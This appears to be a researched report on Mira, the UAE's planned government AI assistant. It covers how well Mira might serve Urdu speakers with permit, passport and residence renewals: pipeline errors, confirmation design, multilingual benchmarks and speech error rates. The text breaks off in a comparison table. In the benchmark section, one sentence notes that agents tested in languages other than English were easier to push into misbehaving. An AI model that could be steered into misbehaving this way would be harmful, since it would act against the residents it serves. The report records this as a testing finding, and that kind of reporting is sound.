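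The same reviewer was delighted to renew from home and avoid the typing centre. Another said they struggled with the form for four days, partly because several services had "Renew" in their names and it was hard to pick the right one. These are only two anecdotes, but both reviewers wrote in English. Some of the demand for typing centres must come from people who can read the forms but find them confusing. Mira is meant to find the right service from a plain description, which could help these users too.

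Employers usually handle work permit applications for their workers. The rules that accompany the labour law require the company's authorised signatory to file the application for a new permit. Larger companies often employ a public relations officer (PRO), the UAE term for someone who deals with government offices, and smaller ones may hire an outside firm. Many workers therefore never see the form. They avoid the language problem but depend on the employer for news about their own status, and an employer who is late with a renewal has little reason to tell them.

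Relatives, roommates and colleagues provide much of the remaining language help, usually for free. Even those who interpret very well can give bad advice, since a cousin who renewed a permit three years ago may not know that the rules have changed. The user may also have to give them a phone, a password or private medical details.

Consulates and home governments give advice in languages that UAE services tend not to offer. *Overseas Workers Resource Centre & Migrant Resource Centres*, a document from India's Ministry of Overseas Indian Affairs, describes a 24-hour helpline in 11 languages, including Telugu, Punjabi and Odia, for Indians working abroad. The document is old, and India has since merged that ministry into its foreign ministry. A consulate can explain a letter, help with a complaint and renew its own country's passports, but it can't renew a UAE residence permit.

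Besides translating, a good typist who submits the same application 30 times a day knows which photographs the system rejects. If the name on the passport differs from the one on the old permit, the typist notices and asks about it before the customer pays.

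## Which permit and passport services do foreign residents use, and where does language get in the way?

Most foreign residents who work in the UAE need a work permit, a residence permit and an Emirates ID. Their home countries issue their passports, although some reports of Mira's first services could give the impression that the UAE does. Employers file most of the applications, so language causes less trouble with the forms than when workers have to understand a contract, notice a wrong detail or find out whether their employer has renewed the permit.

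### Which services are due first

Officials have not confirmed that work permits will be among the services available in March 2027. Saseendran's list from the launch includes residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. The wording allows for other services, but work permits come from MOHRE and do not obviously fit any of these categories.

Ali's list includes work permits, but gives no date for them other than the March start of the whole assistant. It leaves out residence permits, which come first in Saseendran's list. Ali may have changed "residency" to "work permit", since a Pakistani employee usually gets both through the same job. But TAG 91.1 also mentioned work permits, so the government probably does intend Mira to cover them, though it is unclear when.

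The Mira Lab trial in December didn't settle this. Visitors could try passport renewals as well as the residence permit, Emirates ID and contract services, but neither Al Bayan's *حكومة الإمارات تطلق «مختبر ميره» في «جيتكس 2026» لاختبار خدمات المستقبل* (2026) nor Ata listed work permits. The trial is also an imperfect guide to March, because it included services well outside the priority areas, such as boat licences. Al Gergawi said visitors' comments would help government entities prepare for the first phase, which suggests that phase will include many of the services tried there, but not necessarily all.

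One reason to expect Mira to offer work permits early is that employers have usually renewed a worker's contract and work permit in one application. If Mira renewed only the contract, they would still have to renew the permit elsewhere. But MOHRE was still changing its permit procedures in the middle of 2026. In *New MoHRE update reshapes UAE work permit*, Rasheed reported that June that the ministry was asking the public until 30 July how to improve them. If the government keeps to its timetable, work permits will be available through Mira by the end of 2027.

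It is also unclear whether Mira will renew residence permits in Dubai. ICP handles residence permits in the other emirates, but Dubai has its own residency directorate with its own systems, and the Cabinet's order to connect services to Mira went to federal entities. For most of the about four million people who live in Dubai, this question matters more than the one about work permits, because employers apply for those.

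The directorate has built its own assistant, Salama. Geo News' *Dubai to launch WhatsApp visa renewal service, promising one-minute processing* (2026) reported that residents would be able to use it to renew and cancel residence permits over WhatsApp from 7 December, and that renewal could take as little as one minute. That presumably excludes the medical test, which people still had to take first when the directorate presented an earlier version of Salama, according to The National (2025). Geo News, a Pakistani broadcaster, expected the WhatsApp service to be particularly significant for Pakistanis in Dubai but did not mention which languages it would support.

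### Who renews a foreign resident's passport

The UAE renews passports only for its own citizens. At the launch, Al Bayan reported, Sheikh Mohammed gave the example of a citizen renewing a passport or card. Gulf News' *Passport, Emirates ID renewals in UAE set to get faster* reports that ICP's combined renewal of passports and identity cards is also for Emirati citizens. But Ali's article said passport services would be available in several languages, including Urdu, and didn't mention this limit. A Pakistani reader in Sharjah could reasonably conclude that Mira would renew a Pakistani passport.

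Pakistani residents apply for passports through Pakistan's passport authority, either online or at the embassy in Abu Dhabi or the consulate in Dubai. Many staff there speak Urdu, so language is a much smaller obstacle than at a UAE office. Indians, Bangladeshis and Filipinos also renew their passports through their own governments. Mira could at most direct these residents to the right office or website.

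A foreign resident's UAE residence record contains their passport number, so once a new passport arrives, the resident or their sponsor has to ask ICP, or the directorate in Dubai, to enter the new details. A sponsor is the employer or relative through whom a foreigner holds a residence permit. If nobody updates the record, it will not match the new passport, which can cause delays at an airport or with the next application.

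This task was harder to overlook when the residence permit was a sticker in the passport. The UAE stopped issuing the stickers in 2022, and residents now use the Emirates ID as proof of residence. *Recruiting on the mainland*, a page on the federal government's portal, U.ae, still describes a visa stamped in the employee's passport, while Qureos, a recruitment company, correctly explains that the stamp is no longer necessary. An assistant that relied on the portal could lead a worker to look for a stamp that the UAE no longer issues.

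Many people still talk about the visa as if it were part of the passport. An Urdu speaker who tells Mira that his "passport is finishing" may want to renew the passport itself, enter a new passport number or extend his residence permit. A human clerk would check which document was about to expire. Mira is supposed to have access to the residence record, so it could do a similar check and then ask him to confirm. If it took his words literally, it might offer him a service that only citizens can use.

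The rules for identity cards can cause a similar mix-up. ICP has extended the period for renewing an Emirates ID before it expires from six months to a year. One reason was to reduce duplication between passport and identity card services, which applies only to citizens because only they get both from ICP. A foreign resident's card normally expires with the residence permit, so foreign residents should not assume that they can renew a year ahead. An assistant that gave everyone the same answer would mislead most of the people who asked.

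### From job offer to residence permit

An ordinary private-sector employee needs approval from MOHRE to work in the UAE and from ICP, or the Dubai directorate, to live there. Free zones, which are business districts with their own rules, issue work permits through their own authorities. Dubai.ae's official guide, *Employment in Private Sector*, describes the steps. The employee signs a job offer and contract, and the employer applies to MOHRE for a work permit before the employee enters the UAE. The employer then applies for an entry permit, or for a change of status if the employee is already there on a visit visa. The employee then takes a medical test and gives fingerprints, and the employer completes the residence permit.

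The table shows what each step involves for a two-year permit. The fees are approximate and leave out fast-track services.

| Step | Who applies | Who decides | Fee (AED) | Deadline | What the worker reads or signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | Employer | Worker accepts; MOHRE records it | None for the worker | Before the work permit | Signs the offer |
| Work permit | Employer | MOHRE | 250 to 3,450 | Before entry to the UAE | Signs the contract |
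| Entry permit | Employer | ICP or Dubai directorate | A few hundred | Before entry; residence to follow within 60 days | Checks name and job title |
| Medical test | Employer usually books | Health authority | About 300 | Within the 60 days | Registration details and result |
| Emirates ID | Employer or worker | ICP | 240 to 270 | Within the 60 days | Checks personal details |
| Residence permit | Employer | ICP or Dubai directorate | About 450 | Within the 60 days | Usually nothing |
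| Contract renewal, with work permit | Employer | MOHRE | As for the first permit | Normally every two years | Signs the new contract |

The range for work permits comes from Shuraa's *How to Apply for A Dubai Working Visa*, and the residence permit figure adds up charges listed by Qureos: AED 100 to apply, AED 100 for each year and AED 150 for the electronic channel. Both companies sell services to employers, so their figures are less reliable than an official price list. Shuraa attributes the work permit range to the class of company and the skill of the worker, but under the scale that MOHRE introduced in 2022, the fee is AED 250, 1,200 or 3,450 depending on the class of company rather than the worker's skill. MOHRE puts companies that seriously break labour rules in the most expensive class, so their workers' permits cost the most to renew.

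The 60-day limit in the table comes from GDRFA Dubai's service page *Visa Issuance for Foreigners linked with Job Contract*. It gives a foreigner with a work entry visa 60 days from arrival to meet the requirements for residence. The applicant also needs a passport valid for at least six more months. A worker who arrives with little English could easily lose a week or two of the 60 days by going to the wrong medical centre, but the employer usually makes the booking and wants the worker to start soon.

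Employers must pay recruitment costs and the government's employment fees, according to MOHRE guidance summarised in *UAE highlights digital work permits for recruiting workers from abroad* (Al Amir, 2026). Many workers don't know this, and some employers or recruiters charge them anyway. A plain answer in the worker's own language could help more than a perfectly translated form. A worker who asks Mira what a permit costs should learn both the fee and that the employer must pay it.

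The forms have become a smaller obstacle. Rasheed reported that MOHRE had stopped asking for supporting documents for work permits and had cut the number of compulsory fields in some applications by 75% to 97%. But Al Amir later described employers submitting the required documents, so the change may not apply to every permit, or the ministry may now get most documents from other agencies. Employers can also use the Work Bundle platform to enter a recruit's details once for both the work and residence permits, according to U.ae.

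MOHRE has also automated much of the decision. In October 2025 it launched Eye, an AI system that checks the photographs, passports and academic certificates in work permit applications. The ministry approves applications based on this analysis, and its staff step in only in exceptional cases, according to another MOHRE announcement about the same technology fair. The worker's Urdu and the employer's English have little effect at this stage, and a passport photograph with the wrong background would be a bigger problem.

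Language matters most when the worker accepts the job, because the offer fixes the pay, job title and notice period, and the later steps depend on it. Employers have to provide a version in a language the worker understands, but a recruit in Lahore may sign within minutes at an agent's desk. Mira probably couldn't help him, because he is not yet a resident or visitor and has no Emirates ID, which he would need to open a full UAE Pass account. New recruits would therefore get better language support from Mira only after signing the document they most needed to understand. It could help them much more two years later, when the contract comes up for renewal.

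### Domestic workers and families

The family that employs a domestic worker, or a recruitment agency acting for it, applies to MOHRE for the work permit and to the residency authority for the residence permit. In Dubai, families can do much of this on the Dubai Now app. GDRFA Dubai's *Enhancing Digital Experiences* describes a package that covers issuing, renewing and cancelling domestic workers' residence permits, as well as the medical test and identity procedures.

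This is convenient for the family, but the worker may never see the application. If Mira were available in Amharic, an Ethiopian housekeeper could ask it whether the family had renewed her permit, without asking them. She would need her own phone, her own UAE Pass account and enough privacy to use them, and someone who lives in her employer's home may lack any of these.

Family sponsorship is different because the foreign resident is the applicant. According to Dubai.ae's *Residence Visa for Work*, holders of a standard work residence permit can bring family members if they meet salary and accommodation conditions. The usual minimum salary has been AED 4,000 a month, or AED 3,000 with housing. A father who sponsors his wife and two children needs a marriage certificate, birth certificates and a tenancy contract. He has to get some of these documents officially certified and translated into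 Arabic, and keep track of several expiry dates.

Mira could help this father with nearly every step. It could tell him in Urdu which certificate was missing, and it might find his tenancy contract in government records without having to ask him. But people who earn enough to sponsor a family are also more likely to read English well. Most building workers and many drivers earn less than the minimum for sponsorship, so language support wouldn't help them use this service.

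### A driver in Sharjah

A hypothetical Pakistani driver works for a building-supplies company in Sharjah. He speaks Urdu but reads it slowly, and he knows enough English for road signs and delivery notes. His residence permit and Emirates ID expire on 20 April 2027, and his Pakistani passport expires on 10 August. Sharjah is a good test of what Mira could do because ICP, a federal authority, handles residence permits there. This example assumes that by March Mira covers ICP's renewals, as planned, and understands and speaks Urdu, which is less certain.

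| Step | Who has to act | Would help in Urdu change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the expiry dates | Driver | Yes, if he finds out early enough |
| Renewing the passport | Driver, through Pakistan's consulate | Yes, if Mira tells him to do it first |
| Agreeing the new contract | Driver and employer | Yes, if he can still ask for changes |
| Renewing the work permit | Employer | No |
| Taking the medical test | Driver | Occasionally |
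| Renewing the residence permit and Emirates ID | Employer | Only if he spots a mistake or a delay |
| Changing jobs if the company won't renew | Driver and new employer | Yes, if he learns that he can |

The least obvious problem is the passport, which will have less than four months left when the residence permit expires. If ICP requires six months' validity for a renewal, as the Dubai directorate does for a work entry visa, the company's application will fail or stall. The driver may not expect this, because his passport will still be valid in April. If Mira warned him in early March, he could go to the consulate in Dubai, which also serves Sharjah, and might have the new passport in time. A warning in English could also work if a colleague read it to him, but he would have to recognise that it was important enough to show someone.

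The company may also keep his passport in its office safe. Some employers withhold workers' official documents and call it safekeeping, although the labour law forbids it. Mira could tell him in Urdu that he is entitled to have his passport back, but he would still have to ask his manager for it.

Understanding the wording of the new contract could save him the most money. Suppose he earns AED 2,500 a month, of which AED 1,800 is basic pay and the rest is allowances. The company offers him the same total but lowers the basic pay to AED 1,300. This would reduce the payment he gets when he leaves the job, which is 21 days of his last basic pay for each of the first five years. After four years, he would get AED 3,640 under the new contract, compared with AED 5,040 under the old one.

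An Urdu translation of the contract would show him both numbers, but he would have to know what basic pay affects to see the problem. An assistant that compared the two contracts and told him he would lose AED 1,400 would help him more. That would go further than anything officials have promised, since they have described Mira as completing transactions, not as advising one side of a contract. He could still decide to sign, because with a month left on his permit he is in a weak position to bargain.

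Once he has signed, the company does most of the work. VisaGuide.World's *UAE Work Visa*, a commercial guide, advises sponsors to renew within the 30 days before expiry, here from 21 March. The company has to renew the work permit, pay for the medical test and apply to ICP. In Sharjah it also has to buy him health insurance, which became a condition for residence permits in the northern emirates in 2025 and costs from AED 320 a year. With the fees in the earlier table, the total for two years is between about AED 1,900 and AED 5,100. The higher figure is about two months of his pay, which gives a company that is short of money a reason to delay the renewal.

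Urdu support does not affect any of these payments. If the driver asked Mira to renew his residence permit, the current rules would allow it only to tell him that his employer has to apply, and perhaps to send the employer a reminder. Officials have not described such a reminder, but it would be easy to build if Mira could identify both the driver and the employer. It would also help this driver more than being able to fill in a form he isn't allowed to submit.

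The medical test requires little language. A worker has to go to the right centre with his identity card, give blood and have a chest X-ray. If he misread the appointment, he could lose a few days. An unclear X-ray would be more serious, because he might have to return for further tuberculosis tests, and someone would have to explain this in words he understood. The clinic's staff should be the first to do so, as Mira would be a poor substitute.

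He must also keep up his own unemployment insurance, which most private-sector employees have had to hold since 2023 and which costs AED 5 a month at his level of pay. His employer isn't responsible for it, so a company that handles everything else may let it lapse. A short reminder in Urdu, with a way to pay, would solve this.

Finally, suppose the company has done nothing by 10 April, and a manager tells the driver that his papers are "in process". At present he could phone MOHRE, where staff speak Urdu, but he might hesitate because it feels like making a complaint. Asking Mira would be easier. If Mira showed that ICP had received no application, he would know that the manager was wrong or lying.

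His options depend on other people. VisaGuide.World notes that a sponsor can still renew during the grace period after expiry, before fines begin, so the company would still have time. If it refused, he could look for another job. MOHRE issues a transfer permit, which Rasheed says lets an employer hire someone already in the UAE after their previous employment has ended, but the new employer would have to apply for it. Mira could explain this to him in Urdu in a couple of minutes, but he would have only a few weeks to find a company that needed a driver.

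## How would an assistant carry out a request made in Urdu, and how reliable would it be?

The UAE government does not appear to have published Mira's technical design or named the AI model behind it. But most such assistants work similarly, and researchers have tested other systems in Urdu and related languages. An assistant built on a strong current model would probably correctly handle a short, clearly spoken request for a routine renewal, partly because government records can supply most of the details. Noisy recordings, Roman Urdu, names and legal terms are harder, and one wrong word can produce a valid application for the wrong thing.

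### What is known about Mira's design

The closest thing to a supplier list is the list of partners in FedAI, the government's shared platform for agentic AI. The government named the first 17 on 27 November 2026. According to Al Bayan, they include the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and the Canadian model developer Cohere. Neither Al Bayan nor *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) connected any partner with Mira. Federal entities will be able to choose among approved suppliers, so two services in the same Mira conversation could run on different models.

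FedAI will also host open models, which their developers let others run on their own computers. This would help the government reach its target of keeping at least 90% of agentic systems inside secure government infrastructure. But the target could limit quality in smaller languages if the developer of the model that handles Urdu best will not run it on that infrastructure.

Some partners have experience with South Asian languages. Inception, a G42 company that is probably the partner listed as Inception42, helped develop the Hindi model Nanda and the Arabic model Jais. Cohere's Aya Expanse covers 23 languages, including Hindi but not Urdu. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) reports that Arabic.AI, which grew out of a translation company, will contribute its Arabic-language technology. The assistant could still handle Urdu well, since several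 of the other partners offer large general-purpose models.

The government has not published accuracy figures for Mira, and visitors' feedback from Mira Lab would be a poor substitute. Someone could find a renewal easy without noticing that the assistant had requested one year instead of the two he wanted. Gulf News reported that the Cabinet has approved a new section on AI procurement in the federal government's financial policies. That section would be a natural place to require suppliers to report accuracy by language, but the article gives no details of the rules.

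### One spoken request, step by step

The general mechanism is easiest to follow with an example, though Mira may differ from it in detail. Suppose a Pakistani shop supervisor in Sharjah sponsors his wife's residence permit. He signs in with UAE Pass and says:

میری بیوی کا ویزا اگلے مہینے ختم ہو رہا ہے، اسے دو سال کے لیے رینیو کر دیں

In Latin letters this is "Meri biwi ka visa agle mahine khatam ho raha hai, isay do saal ke liye renew kar dein." It means "My wife's visa runs out next month, please renew it for two years."

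Speech recognition turns the recording into text. The software divides the sound into very short slices and measures the strength of different frequencies in each. It then predicts the most likely sequence of words from these measurements and from which words usually occur together. In a noisy shop, it might write *beti* (daughter) instead of *biwi* (wife), because either word fits the sentence.

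The software identifies the language just before this or at the same time. Urdu is unusually difficult to identify because a Hindi speaker could say almost exactly the same sentence. If the software labels the recording as Hindi, it will probably write the words in Devanagari. The meaning would be the same, but the supervisor can't read that script. The assistant could avoid most of these mistakes by letting him choose Urdu once and remembering the choice.

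A language model then has to work out that "visa" here means a residence permit, that the permit is his wife's, and that he wants to extend it. *Khatam* means "finished", and people use it both for a permit that is expiring and for one they want to end. The verb after it distinguishes the two meanings. *Visa khatam hona hai* means that the visa is due to run out, while *visa khatam karna hai* means that the speaker wants to cancel it.

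The model may have learned outdated rules in training, so the assistant next searches official texts and gives the relevant passages to the model, a step called retrieval. The search software usually represents each passage as a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. It can therefore match an Urdu question to an Arabic rule even if they share no words. It may also find a similar passage that doesn't apply, such as the Dubai directorate's rule when the family lives in Sharjah.

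A family member's permit normally can't outlast the sponsor's. If the supervisor's own permit has 14 months left, the assistant should tell him that two years may not be possible. If it missed this rule, it could understand his Urdu perfectly and still prepare an application that ICP would reject.

The assistant then fills in the application. Government systems generally take fixed codes, numbers and dates rather than sentences. The table shows where the main details could come from.

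| Detail | Likely source | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | UAE Pass sign-in | Someone else is using his phone |
| Family member | His words, matched to his family's records | Daughter chosen instead of wife |
| Length of permit | His words | One year instead of two |
| Expiry date | Existing permit | Few, unless the record is wrong |
| Passport number | Existing permit | Number of an old passport |

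Only two of the five details depend on his Urdu. According to 24.ae, the industry minister, Sultan Al Jaber, said at the launch that the ministry had cut the number of fields industrial investors must fill in from 275 to zero, which is an extreme case of this approach. The same cut may not be possible for a family permit, which is a different service.

Before submitting the application, the assistant should read the details back in Urdu and ask him to confirm them. Once he does, it sends the application to ICP's system and tells him the result. Speech software produces the spoken reply from text, which is harder in Urdu because writers normally leave out short vowels. The letters ملک can spell *mulk* (country) or the surname Malik. A mispronunciation would usually just sound odd, but it could confuse a user who is listening for a family member's name.

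### Translating through English or working in Urdu

An assistant can handle the supervisor's request in two main ways. With pivot translation, it translates his Urdu into a main language such as English, does the work in that language, and translates the answer back. With a multilingual model, it can process the Urdu directly and produce the application details and an Urdu reply. Pivot translation is practical for a government because the assistant can use the language in which its model is strongest, and staff who don't read Urdu can inspect the English version when something goes wrong.

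Pivot translation loses information where one language makes a distinction that the other doesn't. *Us ka visa* can mean "his visa" or "her visa", because the Urdu pronoun does not show gender. If the English translation uses "his", the assistant may look for a son when the speaker meant a daughter. Urdu also has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, which both become "uncle" in English. Many Urdu names are ordinary words, so a translation program that doesn't recognise Noor as a name could translate it as "light".

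Translating the answer back into Urdu can also cause problems. English legal wording may become Urdu that is correct but too formal for the user, or the translation may drop the "unless" from a condition such as "unless your employer has already applied".

A model that works directly in Urdu keeps the original words, so it can leave the meaning of *us ka* open and check the family record. But it loses information in less visible ways. Most models have learned from far more English text than Urdu text, so they may know less when asked in Urdu, or answer the same question slightly differently. The methods are also less distinct than they seem. A 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues found that when Meta's Llama 2 models worked in other languages, their intermediate calculations were often closer to English words than to words in those languages.

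Evidence on which method works better has changed with the models. Etxaniz and colleagues reported in 2023 that several open models did better when they first translated questions into English. In 2024, Intrator and colleagues found that Google's larger PaLM 2 model did better with direct processing in 94 of 108 languages. Current models are much stronger than those in either study, so direct processing is now probably the better default for Urdu. A careful design would still store the original recording and an English translation, because a clerk investigating a complaint may need both.

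The assistant has to connect Urdu with rules in Arabic or English whether it translates the request first or works directly in Urdu. If it works in Urdu, it does this during retrieval and form-filling, where a user is less likely to see it.

### Typical mistakes

The table gives a few phrases that Pakistani residents might use and software could misread. Many would confuse a clerk too, but a clerk who wasn't sure would normally ask.

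| User's words | Intended meaning | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| *meri job nai hai* | I have no job | My job is new |
| *kal* | Yesterday | Tomorrow |
| *derh mahina* | A month and a half | One month |
| *dhai hazaar* | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| *kafeel* | Sponsor | Guarantor |
| 03/04/2027 | 3 April | 4 March |

The phrase about the job shows why Roman Urdu is difficult. Careful writers spell "not" as *nahin*, but in phone messages it may appear as *nahi*, *nhi* or *nai*, and *nai* is also the usual spelling of a word for "new". The two words look different in Urdu script. Other Roman Urdu words look like English ones: *do* means "two", *main* can mean "I", and people often write *he* for "is". A program that reads "visa do saal" as English may find no number in it.

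A large language model can usually work out such spellings from the rest of the message, but phone messages are often only four words long, which leaves much less context.

People also mix languages. A driver might type *kafeel ne iqama renew nahi kiya, PRO bolta hai wait karo*, which means "The sponsor hasn't renewed the residence permit, and the PRO says to wait." *Iqama* is Arabic for residence, "renew" and "wait" are English, and "PRO" has a meaning specific to the Gulf. This is ordinary Urdu for someone who has worked in Sharjah for ten years, but a speech system trained mainly on Pakistani news broadcasts may have had few sentences like it in its training data. An assistant designed to identify a single language would have to ignore some of the words.

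Dates would often be easier to handle if assistants relied less on conversation and checked the residence record. *Kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow" in Urdu, and the verb shows which is meant. If the speech software misses the verb, the assistant can't determine whether a permit has expired or is about to. Digits can also cause problems, because computers store the Urdu ۴ and the Arabic ٤ as different characters, although both mean four. An older form may accept only one of them, or neither.

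Names are harder because several spellings can all be right. A Pakistani passport may read "Muhammad Usman", while the Arabic name on the same man's Emirates ID is محمد عثمان. If software turns the Arabic back into Latin letters, it may produce "Mohammed Othman". A simple matching program counts the single-letter changes between two names. Usman is three changes from Othman, the same name, but only two from Usama, a different one. A program that allowed up to two changes would therefore reject Othman as a match for Usman and accept Usama.

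The best remedy is to link records by the 15-digit Emirates ID number or the passport number instead of by name. For a Pakistani marriage certificate that carries no UAE number, the assistant should show the two spellings to the user or a clerk and ask whether they belong to the same person.

Users can misunderstand legal terms even when every word is familiar. Pakistanis in the Gulf use *kafeel* for a sponsor, but in legal Urdu it can mean someone who guarantees another person's debt. A user who reads that his employer is his "guarantor" might think the company would pay his fines or loans. The government could prevent many such errors by making the assistant always use an approved list of Urdu terms, each with a one-sentence explanation.

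### Tests of knowledge

Developers most often use multiple-choice questions to compare how well a model works in different languages. MMLU, a well-known English test, has about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, including law and medicine. OpenAI had it professionally translated into 14 languages, including Hindi and Bengali but not Urdu. The table gives the approximate percentage of correct answers in OpenAI's own reports.

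| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 89 | 82 | 80 |
| o1 (2024) | 92 | 88 | 87 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Not given | 90 | 89 |

Between the first two models, the gap to English fell from seven points to four in Hindi and from nine to five in Bengali. Anthropic's documentation for its 2025 models gave similar results, with Hindi and Bengali scores at roughly 95% to 97% of the English ones. The gap on this test is closing, but partly because some of the questions have wrong or unclear answers, which keeps the best English scores from rising much further.

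MMLU-ProX, which Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, is harder and has the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages, including Urdu, Hindi, Bengali, Nepali, Telugu and Arabic. AI models translated the questions and experts reviewed the translations. Across 36 models, the researchers found gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with plenty of online text and those with little. The largest gaps were mainly in African languages, so readers should not take 24.3% as the gap for Urdu.

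Neither test covers Malayalam, Pashto or Tagalog. Knowledge tests are also an indirect guide to Mira, because an assistant that retrieves the official rule doesn't need to have learned it in training. They are more useful for checking whether a model can read complicated sentences in a language.

### Tests of agents

Tests that require a model to carry out a task are closer to what Mira would do. MAPS, a 2025 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, translated 805 English tasks in areas such as online research, mathematics and software repair into ten other languages, including Hindi and Arabic but not Urdu. Agents generally did worse outside English and were less secure against attempts to make them misbehave. The losses tended to be greater when more of the task was in the other language. That is mildly encouraging for the shop supervisor, whose request contains one sentence of Urdu and whose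 records are in Arabic and English.

MASSIVE-Agents, a 2025 benchmark from Amazon researchers, comes closest to testing the form-filling step. It checks whether models choose the right function for a short everyday request, such as setting an alarm, and fill in its details correctly. It covers 52 languages, including Urdu, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tagalog. The best of 21 models, Amazon's Nova Premier, scored 57% in English, 34% on average across all the languages and about 7% in Amharic. The gap between languages, which is more informative than the scores themselves, was far larger than in the knowledge tests. The Amharic result suggests that Ethiopian domestic workers may not get the same service as office staff. The scores don't predict how often Mira would fail, because the scoring was strict and even the English result was poor.

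*Lost in Execution*, a January 2026 study that tested models in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, helps to explain such failures. It found that models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in the user's language. For example, an application that needs the number 2 might receive دو سال, Urdu for "two years". Adding instructions or translation steps greatly reduced these errors, but results remained below those for English. A government's software can also reject any value that is not on a permitted list and make the assistant try again.

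The models on sale at the end of 2026 are much better at completing long tasks than the older ones these studies tested. Developers seldom publish Urdu results for agents, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. The gap narrowed for Urdu and Hindi in the knowledge tests, so it has probably narrowed for agent tasks too, although those are a different kind of test.

### Speech recognition

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. The supervisor's sentence has 18 words in Urdu. If the software writes "daughter" instead of "wife" and gets everything else right, the error rate is under 6%, but the application is for the wrong person.

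The measure can also exaggerate errors. The sentence ends with *kar dein*, which Urdu writers may join into one word or write as two. If the software joins them and the reference text doesn't, this usually counts as two errors, a rate of 11%, although nothing is wrong. *WER We Stand*, a 2025 comparison of Urdu speech systems by Arif and colleagues, drew attention to such spelling problems. It also found that the best system for people reading aloud was not the best for conversation. Mira's users would be talking, often outdoors or in a shared room, so results from read speech will tend to overstate how well any system would work for them.

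Speech recognition accuracy can vary widely by language. In its 2025 documentation, for example, the speech company ElevenLabs grouped the languages of its Scribe model into bands by word error rate.

| Word error rate | Languages |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | English, Malayalam |
| Over 5%, up to 10% | Hindi, Bengali, Filipino, Nepali, Tamil, Telugu |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | Arabic, Punjabi |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | Urdu, Pashto, Amharic |

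Urdu's position is surprising because it sounds so much like Hindi. Variable spelling probably explains some of the difference, and the software may sometimes have written Urdu speech in Devanagari, which would make nearly every word count as an error. If so, the figure understates how well the model recognised Urdu. The Pashto result is harder to attribute to spelling or script. Malayalam's place in the best band shows that a language doesn't need hundreds of millions of speakers to be recognised well.

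Coverage is improving quickly. In November 2025, Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a family of open speech models for more than 1,600 languages, and reported that the largest model got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of those languages. This result can't be compared directly with those in the table, because one wrong letter makes a whole word count as wrong, so character error rates are normally lower than word error rates. Still, a government can now obtain basic speech recognition for almost any language its residents speak. Making it work for a Pashto speaker on a building site will require recordings of similar speakers, which the government could collect, with permission, from its own phone lines.

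### How small errors add up

Each step in the supervisor's request depends on the steps before it. Five steps come before confirmation: speech recognition, language identification, interpretation, retrieval and form-filling. If each succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86%. Roughly one request in seven would go wrong.

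The 97% figure is an illustration, as nobody has published such figures for Mira. But even a small gap between languages at each step can matter. If every step succeeded 99% of the time in English, about 95% of English requests would succeed, while Urdu requests, at 97% per step, would fail nearly three times as often. For 99% of requests to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

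Real errors are not independent. A bad phone connection might cause the speech software to identify the wrong language and also miss a word, putting two failures on the same request. The overall success rate would be 97% if all the failures fell on the same requests and 85% if they never overlapped. The simple calculation is therefore close to the worst case for five steps at this level.

Later steps can also correct earlier mistakes. If the software writes "daughter" but the supervisor has no daughter on record, the mismatch is a good reason for the assistant to ask again. One weak step can also cause most of the failures. With four steps at 99% and speech recognition at 90%, the overall success rate is again about 86%, but in this case typing the request, or tapping "wife" on a list, would raise it to about 96%. A government that measured only the final success rate would not know which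 of these problems it had.

### What confirmation and human review change

A confirmation step should catch far more mistakes if the user understands it. The table shows how many wrong applications would be submitted under different checks, assuming 1,000 requests and the 86% success rate. The shares of mistakes caught are assumptions, chosen to show the size of the effect.

| Check before submission | Wrong applications per 1,000 |
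|---|---|
| None | 141 |
| English screen, on which the user notices 20% of mistakes | 113 |
| Spoken Urdu summary, in which the user notices 80% | 28 |
| The same summary, after which staff find half of the remaining mistakes | 14 |

Good confirmation would let the 113 users who noticed a mistake in the Urdu summary avoid submitting a wrong application. They would still lose about a minute correcting the mistake or starting again, so confirmation does not make the assistant pleasant to use.

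The assistant has to produce the summary from the details it is about to submit. If it only repeated the supervisor's sentence, it could say "your wife" in flawless Urdu while the application contained the daughter's file number. He would agree, and the confirmation would make matters worse by recording his consent. A safer design takes fixed Urdu sentences that a translator has checked and fills in the name, permit length and fee directly from the application.

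Long summaries also tend to fail, because people who have to approve 12 details will often press "yes" without listening to the end. For this request, the assistant could ask the supervisor only about what came from his speech: whether the permit is for his wife, whom it would name, and whether he wants it for two years. It could leave out the file number, which he can't usefully confirm.

Users can only catch errors about things they know. The supervisor knows who his wife is, but he may not know that her permit can't outlast his. A clerk at ICP is more likely to catch that, and would also notice an old passport number. But a clerk who sees only the finished application can't tell that one year should have been two, because both are legal. Someone who understands Urdu would have to listen to the recording to catch that mistake.

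Checking every request like this would remove much of the benefit of automation. The assistant could instead pass only doubtful requests to a person, such as those where the speech software had low confidence in an important word, the name didn't match the record or the user rejected the summary twice. A person should also check cancellations, even when the software's confidence is high, because the Urdu for ending a permit is so close to the Urdu for a permit being about to end. MOHRE already has Urdu-speaking phone staff who could take these cases if they received the original recording along with the assistant's version of it.

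## What happened when other governments offered assistants in many languages?

Mira has no record of public use yet, so the closest evidence comes from assistants in India, New York City, Ukraine and Abu Dhabi. Governments report heavy use of some of them, but none appears to have published how accurate its assistant is in each language. India has the most experience with South Asian languages, and the assistants in Ukraine and Abu Dhabi can complete transactions. Outsiders have thoroughly tested only New York's assistant. They found it unreliable even in English, and the city closed it in February 2026.

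| Assistant | Languages | Completes transactions? | Published use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jugalbandi, India | 10 in 2023 | No | None recent | Unclear |
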